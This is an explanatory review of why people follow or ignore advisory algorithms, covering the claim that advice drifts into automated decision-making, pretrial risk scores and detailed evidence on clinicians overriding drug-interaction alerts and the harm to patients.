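# Why people ignore advisory algorithms: alert override, judicial discretion and algorithm aversion

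## What advisory algorithms are, and the claim that their advice becomes the decision

An advisory algorithm gives a warning, a score or a recommendation, while a person keeps the formal power to decide. Hospitals, courts, police forces, employment offices and child-protection agencies use them. Some run on machine learning, but many are older and simpler, such as a list of drug pairs that doctors should not combine or a points scale that scores a defendant's record.

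A familiar example in hospitals is prescribing software, which warns a doctor when a newly ordered drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor can cancel the order or go ahead. A familiar example in American courtrooms is the pretrial risk score. Before a judge decides whether a defendant may await trial at home, an algorithm estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a new offence. The court may pair that estimate with a recommendation, which the judge can follow or depart from. An override is a decision, right or wrong, that goes against the algorithm's warning or recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes the new drug anyway or a judge detains someone whom the algorithm marked for release.

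Many legal rules depend on a person being involved in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that prescribe some human role. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that an official retains discretion, and seven require the human involvement to be "meaningful". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts re-arrest, provided that they exercised discretion over each defendant. These rules protect people only if the official who can overrule the algorithm actually examines its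 advice.

### The drift thesis

The drift thesis is the claim that a system introduced only to advise comes to decide in practice, because its reviewers stop checking it. This can happen without any change to the law or the software. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for a process in which a human rubber-stamps decisions that a machine has in effect already made. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that an operator who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has made the process equivalent to an automated one. The EDPS therefore wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to design their safeguards accordingly.

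The strongest version of the claim assumes that reviewers are competent and conscientious, and blames their working conditions, starting with workload. Organisations usually install these systems to speed up decisions, and giving staff enough time to judge every case afresh would lose much of the time saved. Wagner cites an estimate from Frontex, the EU border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and describes social media moderators who get a few seconds for each post. The EDPS describes Poland's employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to change a classification, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because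 they feared scrutiny from above.

Loss of practice makes the problem worse. Green and the EDPS both draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automating part of a job can leave people with the hardest parts while the skills they need for them decay. An organisation that installs a system because it outperforms the staff then relies on the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one's own, so oversight is harder than the original task. Reviewers who seldom work through a case unaided then have less and less basis for disagreeing with the system.

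Agreeing with the algorithm is also the safer choice for a cautious official who fears blame, even one who privately doubts the advice. The EDPS observes that operators may decline to override a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant is arrested again, there is a written prediction on file that the judge ignored. If the score was low, the judge can point to it.

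This last mechanism is easy to confuse with the "moral crumple zone", a term Elish (2019) introduced in *Moral Crumple Zones* for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails. People can be blamed in this way for following the machine. Green recounts a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. An officer who watched this happen would learn to distrust the next match. So fear of blame pushes reviewers towards deference only where an organisation punishes them more severely for wrongly departing from the advice than for wrongly following it.

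Legal scholars have drawn sweeping conclusions from arguments of this sort. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the motives behind Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed to serve any of them. He wants the law to foster human agency without relying only on a person in the loop.

Much of the evidence for the thesis describes conditions that would make checking difficult, but does not show that checking stopped. Wagner's judgment that border police would hardly ever disregard a lead from a passenger-screening system rests partly on conversations with people who know the field. The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending, as a classic case of deference because its scores guided officers' decisions on whom to charge.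 But a score that never guided a decision would have no purpose, as Green himself argues against the Wisconsin court, which approved COMPAS partly because the score had supposedly made no difference to the sentence. Influence alone therefore does not show that the advice has become the decision. The thesis also requires that officials followed scores they would have rejected had they looked properly, and there are measured cases of that, though they come from particular settings.

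Green's position is also broader than the drift thesis, for which writers often cite him. He reports that police have followed plainly wrong matches, which fits the thesis. But he also reports that judges across the United States regularly depart from their risk scores, usually to detain people whom the algorithm would release, and often in ways that widen racial disparities. Judges who reject advice that often have not handed the decision to the machine. Green argues that people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and so err in both directions. He therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, before they adopt it.

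### Misuse and disuse

Well before governments took up risk scores, researchers had separate names for relying on automation too much and too little. Writing about automation in general in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse leads operators to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions, while disuse, they wrote, is commonly caused by false alarms. They used a third term, "abuse", for managers and designers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and they held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

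*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often underuse automated aids (disuse) and often overrely on them (misuse). The drift thesis predicts that misuse will prevail wherever a machine advises and a person reviews. Frequent overrides are the obvious evidence against it, and clinicians override most of the drug-interaction warnings they see. But some of those warnings deserve to be ignored, so overriding them isn't necessarily disuse.

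### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a reviewer can follow or ignore it. This gives four possible outcomes, shown here for a warning about a prescription.

| | The warning is right | The warning is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | Correct reliance: the doctor cancels a harmful order | Over-reliance: the doctor cancels a safe and useful order |
| The doctor ignores it | Under-reliance: the doctor prescribes the harmful combination | Appropriate override: the doctor goes ahead with a safe order |

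Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. An override is appropriate if independent reviewers judge it to have been right or the later outcome shows that it was. A doctor can also over-rely on a system that gives no warning, by assuming that an order is safe when the system has missed a danger. Psychologists call this an omission error, and they call acting on bad advice a commission error. Omission errors do not appear in counts of overrides.

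An override rate is the sum of the table's bottom row divided by the total, so it combines under-reliance with appropriate override. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 warnings, 10 of them correct, and both have an override rate of 90%. Doctors at one clinic might follow all 10 correct warnings, while doctors at the other follow 10 wrong ones and override every correct one. A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because even a careful reviewer will rarely disagree with an algorithm that is rarely wrong.

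Regulators have nonetheless used the override rate as a test. One of Wagner's seven signs of quasi-automation is that the operator very rarely disagrees with the machine; others include too little time and training. Green found that European and British data protection authorities similarly warn in their guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if humans agree with the machine too often. He objects that requiring overrides gives the appearance of quality control without the substance, because people tend to override in harmful ways. The test can at most detect a reviewer who never disagrees, and it gives organisations a reason to produce disagreements, whether good or bad.

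Even the four-way table doesn't show what the person would have decided alone. A doctor who was about to cancel the order anyway has followed the warning without relying on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who receive AI advice. Several of these experiments reported how often participants agreed with the advice or switched to it, but Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. Most of the experimenters recorded a participant's own answer before revealing the advice, which separates people who were already right from those whom the advice corrected. Hospitals and courts rarely keep such a record, and 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so the clearest measurements come mostly from people with the least professional experience.

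### When it pays to ignore a warning

Whether a doctor should heed a warning depends first on how likely it is to be true. A system's positive predictive value is the share of its warnings that turn out to be true. It can be very low even when the system is good at detecting danger.

If 50 of 10,000 prescription orders are dangerous, a system that flags 90% of dangerous orders and 10% of safe ones will issue 45 true warnings and 995 false ones. Only 4.3% of its warnings are true, a share called its positive predictive value. The share is this low because dangerous orders are rare. If 500 of the 10,000 orders were dangerous, the same system would issue 450 true warnings and 950 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise to 32%.

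Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) argued that because dangerous conditions are usually rare, even very sensitive warning devices with strict thresholds produce mostly false warnings, and operators often respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, reached the same conclusion about cars, where collisions are so infrequent that only a small proportion of alarms will precede one. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse of automation on designers who choose how readily an alarm should sound without considering how rarely the danger occurs.

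A low positive predictive value does not by itself justify dismissal, because the two possible mistakes differ in cost. Let *H* be the harm from ignoring a true warning, and let *C* be the cost of heeding a false one, which might include a delayed treatment, a less effective substitute drug and the doctor's time. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is true. Ignoring it carries an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and heeding it an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Heeding pays when *p* × *H* is the larger of the two, which rearranges to

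*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

With the 1,040 warnings above, *p* is 4.3%, and the answer turns on the ratio of *H* to *C*.

| Harm of ignoring a true warning | Threshold for heeding | Cost of dismissing all 1,040 | Cost of heeding all 1,040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times *C* | 4.8% | 900 *C* | 995 *C* |
| 50 times *C* | 2.0% | 2,250 *C* | 995 *C* |

If dismissing a true warning does 20 times as much harm as obeying a false one, a doctor who dismisses every warning does better than one who obeys every warning, but at 50 times the harm that doctor does much worse. The break-even ratio is about 22. In both cases the override rate is 100%, and 995 of the 1,040 dismissed warnings, or 96%, were false. A hospital could therefore find that nearly every override was appropriate and still be wrong to tolerate the habit, if the few exceptions are serious enough.

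The calculation treats all warnings as alike, but doctors don't have to. They hold private information, meaning facts available to the human decision-maker but not to the algorithm. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Suppose such knowledge lets a doctor split the warnings into two piles of 520, one with 40 of the true warnings and the other with 5. A warning then has a 7.7% chance of being true in the first pile and a 1.0% chance in the second, so the doctor should heed the first pile and dismiss the second whether the harm is 20 or 50 times *C*. The total loss falls to 580 *C* when the harm is 20 times *C*, and to 730 *C* when it is 50 times, well below the loss from heeding every warning or dismissing every warning. This doctor overrides half of all warnings, and a chart review would find that 5 of those overrides were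 errors.

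## Drug-interaction alerts: how often clinicians override them, and why

Deciding whether to heed or dismiss a warning takes a moment's attention. Prescribing software logs every drug-interaction alert and the clinician's response, which makes it possible to check whether clinicians give alerts that attention.

### From order to override

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied the prescribing software in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston. The software checked each new drug against the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 interaction rules that the hospital group had taken from commercial databases and reviewed in its own committee. If a doctor prescribed simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, for a patient already taking amlodipine for high blood pressure, the pair matched a rule and a window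 opened, interrupting the order.

The alert window described the interaction and often recommended a course of action. The doctor could cancel the order or override the alert, but an override required a reason from a short list: the doctor would monitor the patient, the doctor would change the dose, the patient had tolerated both drugs before, no good substitute existed, or "Other". The doctor could also order a follow-up laboratory test before the prescription went through.

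This was a Level 2 alert, for interactions likely to cause serious injury. Life-threatening combinations triggered Level 1 alerts, which were hard stops, meaning they blocked the order unless the doctor took a further step. In Boston that step was discontinuing the interacting drug. Level 3 alerts, for less serious interactions, appeared on the screen without interrupting the order.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes a more demanding procedure at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, where a doctor who overrides a "very severe" alert must type a reason and confirm it with a password. A pharmacist later reviews overrides and sends the doctor a recommendation if the combination still looks dangerous.

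### How often clinicians override

Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled published override rates and estimated an overall rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is an unreviewed preprint submitted to *JMIR Human Factors* in November 2025, and no journal version seems to have appeared.

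Earlier reviews found similar rates. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of many kinds of drug alert in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. They did not pool the rates, but their range for interaction alerts, 56.3% to 95.6%, is almost identical. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a higher rate of 90% (interval 85% to 95%).

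The ten-point gap between the pooled figures probably reflects which studies each review included, rather than a change in how doctors behave. In the 2024 review, I², an estimate of the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 100%. When studies differ that much, the average depends heavily on which ones are included and is a poor guide to any one hospital. Clinicians in the Boston practices overrode 60% of their interaction alerts. In Leuven, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts over two years. Physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

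Alerts can change prescribing even when doctors override most of them. The doctors in Leuven accepted 4,521 very severe alerts over the two years, and 84 of the 173 who answered a survey said an alert had led them to change a prescription in the past three months. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which found some benefit to prescribing.

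### Overload or desensitisation

Some clinicians, though, accept almost no drug alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and drug allergies. Their median acceptance rate was 0.0%, and three-quarters of them accepted no more than 0.3% of their alerts. They also received 1,266,325 clinical reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, and the median clinician accepted 19.4% of those.

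Researchers usually attribute such override rates to alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to warnings because the warnings are too numerous, repetitive or irrelevant. Ancker and colleagues pointed out that the term covers two mechanisms. In cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss useful warnings among the useless ones. A hospital could then help by cutting useless alerts and simplifying the work. In desensitisation, clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it, so a hospital would do better to retire old alerts or change their appearance.

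To test the overload hypothesis, the researchers compared clinicians on how much work they did, how complex it was, and how many of their alerts repeated an earlier one to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. They used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand. To test desensitisation, they tracked monthly acceptance of reminders that the network introduced during the study, starting from launch. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined.

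Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year accepted alerts about as often as the others. But the likelihood that a clinician would accept any given reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative falls, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more reminder per visit.

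Neither figure applies to drug alerts. For these, each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated alerts was associated with 16% lower acceptance, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no effect. Clinicians who saw more drug alerts per visit did not accept a significantly smaller share of them, but acceptance was already below 1%, which left little room for it to fall.

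The desensitisation test did not show the predicted decline. Responses to only one of six new reminders peaked early and then fell. That reminder prompted clinicians to give flu vaccine to patients over 65, and Ancker and colleagues suspected that patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But the test was small, with 46 clinicians, and included no drug alerts. Clinicians who typically saw more than 4,000 reminders a year may also have lost most of their responsiveness before the study began. The paper cites a study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. It also cites a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. The New York data therefore support one version of overload, through volume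 and repetition, for reminders in one network, but leave largely unexplained why clinicians reject nearly all drug alerts.

Repeats made up 31.8% of the drug alerts that the median clinician received. Clinicians who had overridden the first alert about a patient overrode 99.9% of the later ones, and even those who had accepted the first overrode 58.4%. So clinicians had usually made up their minds about a warning after seeing it once, if not before. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or, having had less training in pharmacology, rely more on the software's advice.

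### Measuring alert fatigue

To test whether alert fatigue explains overrides, researchers need a way to tell whether a clinician has it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for one in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review gave an operational definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. The others reported quantities such as override rates, mostly without saying what level would indicate fatigue. Only three reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

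An override rate cannot measure alert fatigue, because it also counts appropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences, though they describe the proposal as untested. None of the override rates given so far meets this definition, because none combines a baseline with a judgment of which responses were appropriate. The New York test of desensitisation followed clinicians over time, but it counted acceptances without assessing whether they were appropriate.

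Clinicians' accounts suggest that alert fatigue may have no single threshold. Newton and colleagues (2026) interviewed hospital staff for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* and concluded that fatigue lies on a continuum. Staff experienced it differently depending on their mood, their knowledge of the alerts, the type of shift and the time of day.

### Why so many alerts are irrelevant

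A simpler explanation for many overrides is that the alert did not call for any action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues, 2022), two specialist physicians reviewed the records of 274 patients aged 65 or over at two Swedish health centres. The software had issued 405 interaction alerts for these patients, and the physicians thought further action was justified for 35 of them (9%). For all 20 alerts where the relevant safeguard was blood-clotting tests for a patient on warfarin, doctors were already running the tests. In 25 of the 32 cases where the patient needed to take two drugs at different times of day, someone had already explained this. Another 41 alerts involved a drug that the patient took only when needed.

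The 9% is not quite a positive predictive value, because an alert about a danger the doctor has already dealt with may still be correct. Tukukino and colleagues add that earlier alerts may be why doctors were monitoring these patients so well. Their two assessors agreed only moderately after correcting for chance (kappa = 0.44).

Part of the problem is that the companies that compile interaction databases do not have the patient's record. As Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) explain in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, these companies therefore rate generic situations rather than individual ones. An interaction that is dangerous only at a high dose, or only in a patient with poor kidney function, can trigger the same alert for everybody. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug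 interaction algorithms*, think that clinicians probably override most interaction warnings for this reason, and set out to write rules that use data already in the patient's record.

The Leuven software also did not check whether patients would take the drugs at the same time. It flagged any two interacting drugs prescribed within seven days of each other. About half of all very severe alerts (49.8%) concerned a newer type of oral blood thinner and a second blood thinner, usually heparin. Hospital doctors often switch patients from one to the other, and the software treated the switch as a combination. Doctors overrode 92.2% of these alerts, mostly with the comment "no concurrent therapy". Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these overrides and found that the patient's treatment really did overlap in only 88. A further 31.8% of the very severe alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can both disturb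 the heart's rhythm by lengthening the QT interval. The software did not use the patient's own QT measurement from an electrocardiogram, so it issued alerts even for patients whose interval was normal.

Critics of these databases also blame liability. A company that leaves out an interaction may be sued if a patient is harmed, while listing a trivial one carries very little risk. This would lead companies to list many weak interactions, but the explanation is inferred from their incentives and has not been measured.

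Finally, many alerts come too late. They appear when the doctor enters the order, after he or she has chosen the drug and perhaps discussed it with the patient. If the order renews an old prescription, the decision may be years old. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process these drugs. Whether the patient had taken the painkiller before strongly influenced whether the clinician overrode the alert. Clinicians were more likely to accept the alert the longer it had been since the last prescription, with a breakpoint at 409 days.

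### What "will monitor" means

Many systems require doctors to give a reason for an override, and the most common reasons are promises to take some precaution. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 177 different reasons from 10 American sites. One site offered three reasons and another offered 100, some of them unrelated to interactions. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: "will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk". In Medina, the most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%).

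Slight and colleagues checked whether clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts took the precautions they said they would. They took the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in the Boston practices and drew eight overrides from each, 496 in all. The clinicians had chosen "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9% of them. An academic pharmacist then searched the patients' charts for the relevant test within a set period, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin. Among 121 overrides that were otherwise appropriate, clinicians had done the monitoring in 43, or 35.5%. Those who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases.

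The recorded reasons could also make an override look less justified than it may have been. In 80 cases the clinician selected "Other" and typed no explanation, but the charts contained a possible justification for 70 of them. A coded reason is therefore weak evidence of what the clinician was thinking. A clinician who has to choose a reason before the order can proceed may mean to monitor the patient and forget, or may pick whichever option closes the window, and the chart looks the same in both cases. Wright and colleagues note that monitoring usually requires a separate step after the alert has gone, and they recommend letting clinicians act from within the alert. But the Boston software already offered to order the test from the alert, and only about a third of the promised monitoring happened. These clinicians were the ones who overrode alerts most, so the proportion may be higher among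 others.

The typed reasons in Leuven were more useful, since a pharmacist could check "no concurrent therapy" against the drug chart.

### Tiering and tailoring

Hospitals have tried to regain clinicians' attention by dropping weak alerts, ranking the rest by severity (tiering), and using patient data to decide when to show them (tailoring). The Boston hospital group had repeatedly pruned its alert rules and divided them into severity levels, and its clinicians accepted 40% of alerts. Slight and colleagues compared this with an earlier study, in which the alert threshold was too low and physicians overrode 89.4% of high-severity interaction alerts. The two studies covered different alerts at different times, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to pruning.

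*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* recounts a comparison of two hospitals in 2004. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital whose software did not. The rate may have been 100% only because the most severe alerts were hard stops, which doctors cannot override, as in Boston.

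Severity ranking is also limited because it grades how bad an interaction would be, without showing whether this patient faces it, which is why clinicians in Leuven still overrode 88% of the most severe alerts. Ranking can still help a hospital identify alerts to switch off. In the Swedish study, 199 of the 405 alerts were in the lowest of the three categories, and the assessors saw no reason to act on any of those 199. Without that category, the share of alerts that justified action would have risen from 9% to 17%.

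Removing irrelevant alerts can also lower the override rate without changing how anyone responds to the remaining ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. Suppose pharmacists at such a hospital see 1,000 alerts and accept 70. If the hospital removes 500 alerts that they always dismissed, they will accept the same 70 out of 500, and the override rate will fall from 93% to 86%. They will also save the time they spent on the other 500.

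Conversely, a large cut in alerts may hardly change the override rate. If Leuven had dropped every alert about two blood thinners, it would have halved its very severe alerts, but the override rate for the rest would still have been about 84%. This may partly explain why the 2024 review found that override rates were still high in systems that had greatly reduced their alerts.

Tailoring looks more promising because it removes alerts that do not apply to the individual patient. Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite several studies in which it substantially cut the number of interaction alerts, though fewer alerts do not necessarily mean that clinicians heed more of the rest. For Leuven, they recommend a screening period specific to each interaction, which would remove most warnings about switches between blood thinners while keeping those about real overlaps.

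### Dismissal without reading

Some clinicians dismiss alerts too quickly to have read them. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, a study of a different hospital alert, treats a dismissal in under one second as probably automatic because the window contained so much clinical information. In the interviews by Newton and colleagues, one person described being "so used to clicking boxes" and another compared the work to a game of whack-a-mole.

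Whether overriding an alert counts as independent judgment depends on what the doctor worked out beforehand. A doctor who dismisses a warning because it appears at every routine switch of blood thinner is applying an earlier judgment to a new case. Dismissing every warning of that type can be the best policy, but it will miss the unusual patient for whom the warning is correct, and it requires the doctor to notice which type of alert has appeared.

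Reflexive dismissal of alerts only partly fits the drift thesis. Doctors stop checking the advice, as the thesis predicts, but their original orders go ahead instead of the system's recommendations. A person still decides, though no one has examined the advice. A regulator who tested for quasi-automation by measuring how often staff disagree with the system would find no problem on a ward where every doctor dismissed every alert unread.

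Ray and colleagues suggest looking for fatigue in override data by comparing types of alert. If clinicians override every type at a similar rate, whatever its relevance, fatigue is a likely cause. If the rates differ, clinicians are probably judging each type separately, though perhaps badly. The Leuven data allow a rough version of this test, because pharmacists reviewed many of the overrides.

| Drug pair in Leuven | Alerts that doctors overrode | Reviewed overrides in which pharmacists recommended a change |
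|---|---|---|
| Factor Xa inhibitor (a newer blood thinner) with another blood thinner | 92.4% | 80 of 7,216 (1.1%) |
| Drug that the liver enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down, with a drug that speeds up the enzyme | 92.4% | 19 of 107 (17.8%) |
| Valproic acid (for epilepsy) with a carbapenem antibiotic | 88.9% | 10 of 63 (15.9%) |
| Simvastatin or atorvastatin with certain macrolide antibiotics | 86.6% | 60 of 477 (12.6%) |
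| Droperidol or pimozide (antipsychotics) with a macrolide antibiotic | 43.4% | 0 of 57 (0%) |

Doctors overrode the first two kinds of alert at the same rate, although pharmacists wanted a change about 16 times as often in the CYP3A4 cases. Of the 23 drug pairs with more than 100 alerts each, 18 had override rates above 80%. This pattern fits doctors dismissing alerts out of habit better than it fits them judging each one. The antipsychotic pair was an exception. Doctors heeded more than half of those warnings, and the pharmacists found nothing to correct in the overrides they reviewed.

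The doctors' response to the pharmacists also suggests that they had not weighed every alert they dismissed. Pharmacists recommended a change for 453 overrides, and doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations after rejecting the software's warnings about the same drugs. The pharmacists had set aside 97% of the overrides before contacting anyone, so their warnings were far more likely to be right. They were also colleagues who had reviewed the individual patient's treatment, and the Leuven figures don't show how much of the acceptance was due to better warnings and how much to hearing them from a person.

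## Drug-interaction alerts: what overriding costs patients

An inappropriate override puts a patient at risk, but many patients who take a risky combination of drugs come to no harm. In the Boston primary care practices, Slight and colleagues judged 338 of the 496 overrides they sampled (68.2%) to be appropriate. The other 158 raised the patient's risk of conditions such as a sharp fall in blood pressure (28.5%), a toxic reaction to excess serotonin called serotonin syndrome (21.5%), and heart damage (16.5%). The figures do not show how many patients developed these conditions.

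The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on who writes the criteria. Every research team in the review by Poly and colleagues wrote its own, and the share for interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. Two of the studies covered alerts from the same three years and shared several investigators, yet the share was 68.2% in one and 12% in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied the same criteria in the same way.

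To count actual harm, researchers have to check patients' charts after an override for adverse drug events, which are injuries from the use of a medicine. Only five of the 23 studies in the review did this. All five found more events after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. Adrian Wong, a pharmacist working with the Boston group, led three of the five studies.

### Overrides in intensive care

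The most detailed of the three studies, by Wong and colleagues (2018), covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from July 2016 to April 2017. Intensive care patients are especially vulnerable to harmful drug combinations because they receive many high-risk drugs and their bodies process drugs differently. The researchers examined 2,448 overrides of the types of alert that were frequent or serious in a pilot study, and 1,806 of these overrides involved interactions. Two pharmacists independently reviewed each override against preset criteria, such as whether the patient had already been taking the drug at home without trouble, and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

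The patient received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides. For each of these, one researcher summarised the patient's notes and test results, and two others, who did not know the pharmacists' verdict on the override, decided whether an adverse drug event had occurred. They found 56 events, some definite and some potential.

Wong and colleagues reported 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Both figures are unweighted averages of the rates for five types of alert, which Poly and colleagues list separately, so the 41 overrides of dose alerts count as much as the 1,806 overrides of interaction alerts. For interaction alerts alone, the pharmacists judged 82.0% of overrides appropriate, and the rates were 11.4 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 overridden interaction alerts after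 which the patient received the drug.

| Pharmacists' verdict | Overrides | Events per 100 | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 820 | 2.0 | 16 |
| Inappropriate | 180 | 11.4 | 21 |

The inappropriate overrides, under a fifth of the total, therefore account for about 56% of the events, or 58% using the averaged rates. Both calculations assume that patients were as likely to receive the drug after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. On these figures, a clinician who could identify the 180 inappropriate overrides in advance might avoid more than half of the events by heeding fewer than one alert in five. But about 89% of those 180 overrides led to no recorded event, and the remaining 44% of events followed overrides that the pharmacists had judged appropriate.

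Most of the events are also weak evidence of injury. The reviewers called only four of the 56 definite, meaning that only the drug could have caused them, and three of those followed allergy alerts. At most one of the 1,806 interaction overrides therefore led to a definite event. The other 52 events might have had another cause. Critical illness itself can cause confusion, for example. Thirty-six of the 56 were QT intervals above 500 milliseconds on an electrocardiogram, and Wong and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers might not have counted these as events.

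One event was life-threatening. A patient who took the antiviral drug ritonavir at home was started on trazodone despite an interaction alert, while also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed the event as possibly related to the override, because the patient's QT interval was already 535 milliseconds on admission.

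The pharmacists considered a patient's QT interval on arrival when they judged an override, and a later reading above 500 milliseconds counted as an event. A patient who arrived with a long interval was therefore more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to have an event, whatever drugs the doctors then gave. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and an organ failure score, the odds of an event were still about six times higher after an inappropriate override. They did not adjust for the interval on arrival, so some of that difference may reflect the risk patients already faced.

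The study also compares overrides only with other overrides. It has no group of similar patients whose doctors heeded the same alerts, so it cannot show how many events heeding them would have prevented. A doctor who withholds a sedative because of an alert may have to use another one with its own risks. Patients with inappropriate overrides stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer on average, but because the study was observational, it is unclear whether the overrides lengthened the stays or whether sicker patients had both longer stays and harder prescribing decisions. The researchers also looked for events only until discharge, and the muscle damage that some drugs can cause in combination with simvastatin usually takes longer to develop.

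That delay matters for another finding from the same hospital. In 2015 it replaced its own prescribing software with a commercial product that had no hard stops. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) examined overrides of alerts that the new software labelled "contraindicated". In three months clinicians overrode 73 of these alerts, and in 43 cases the patient received both drugs. A pharmacist searched the 43 charts and found no adverse drug events.

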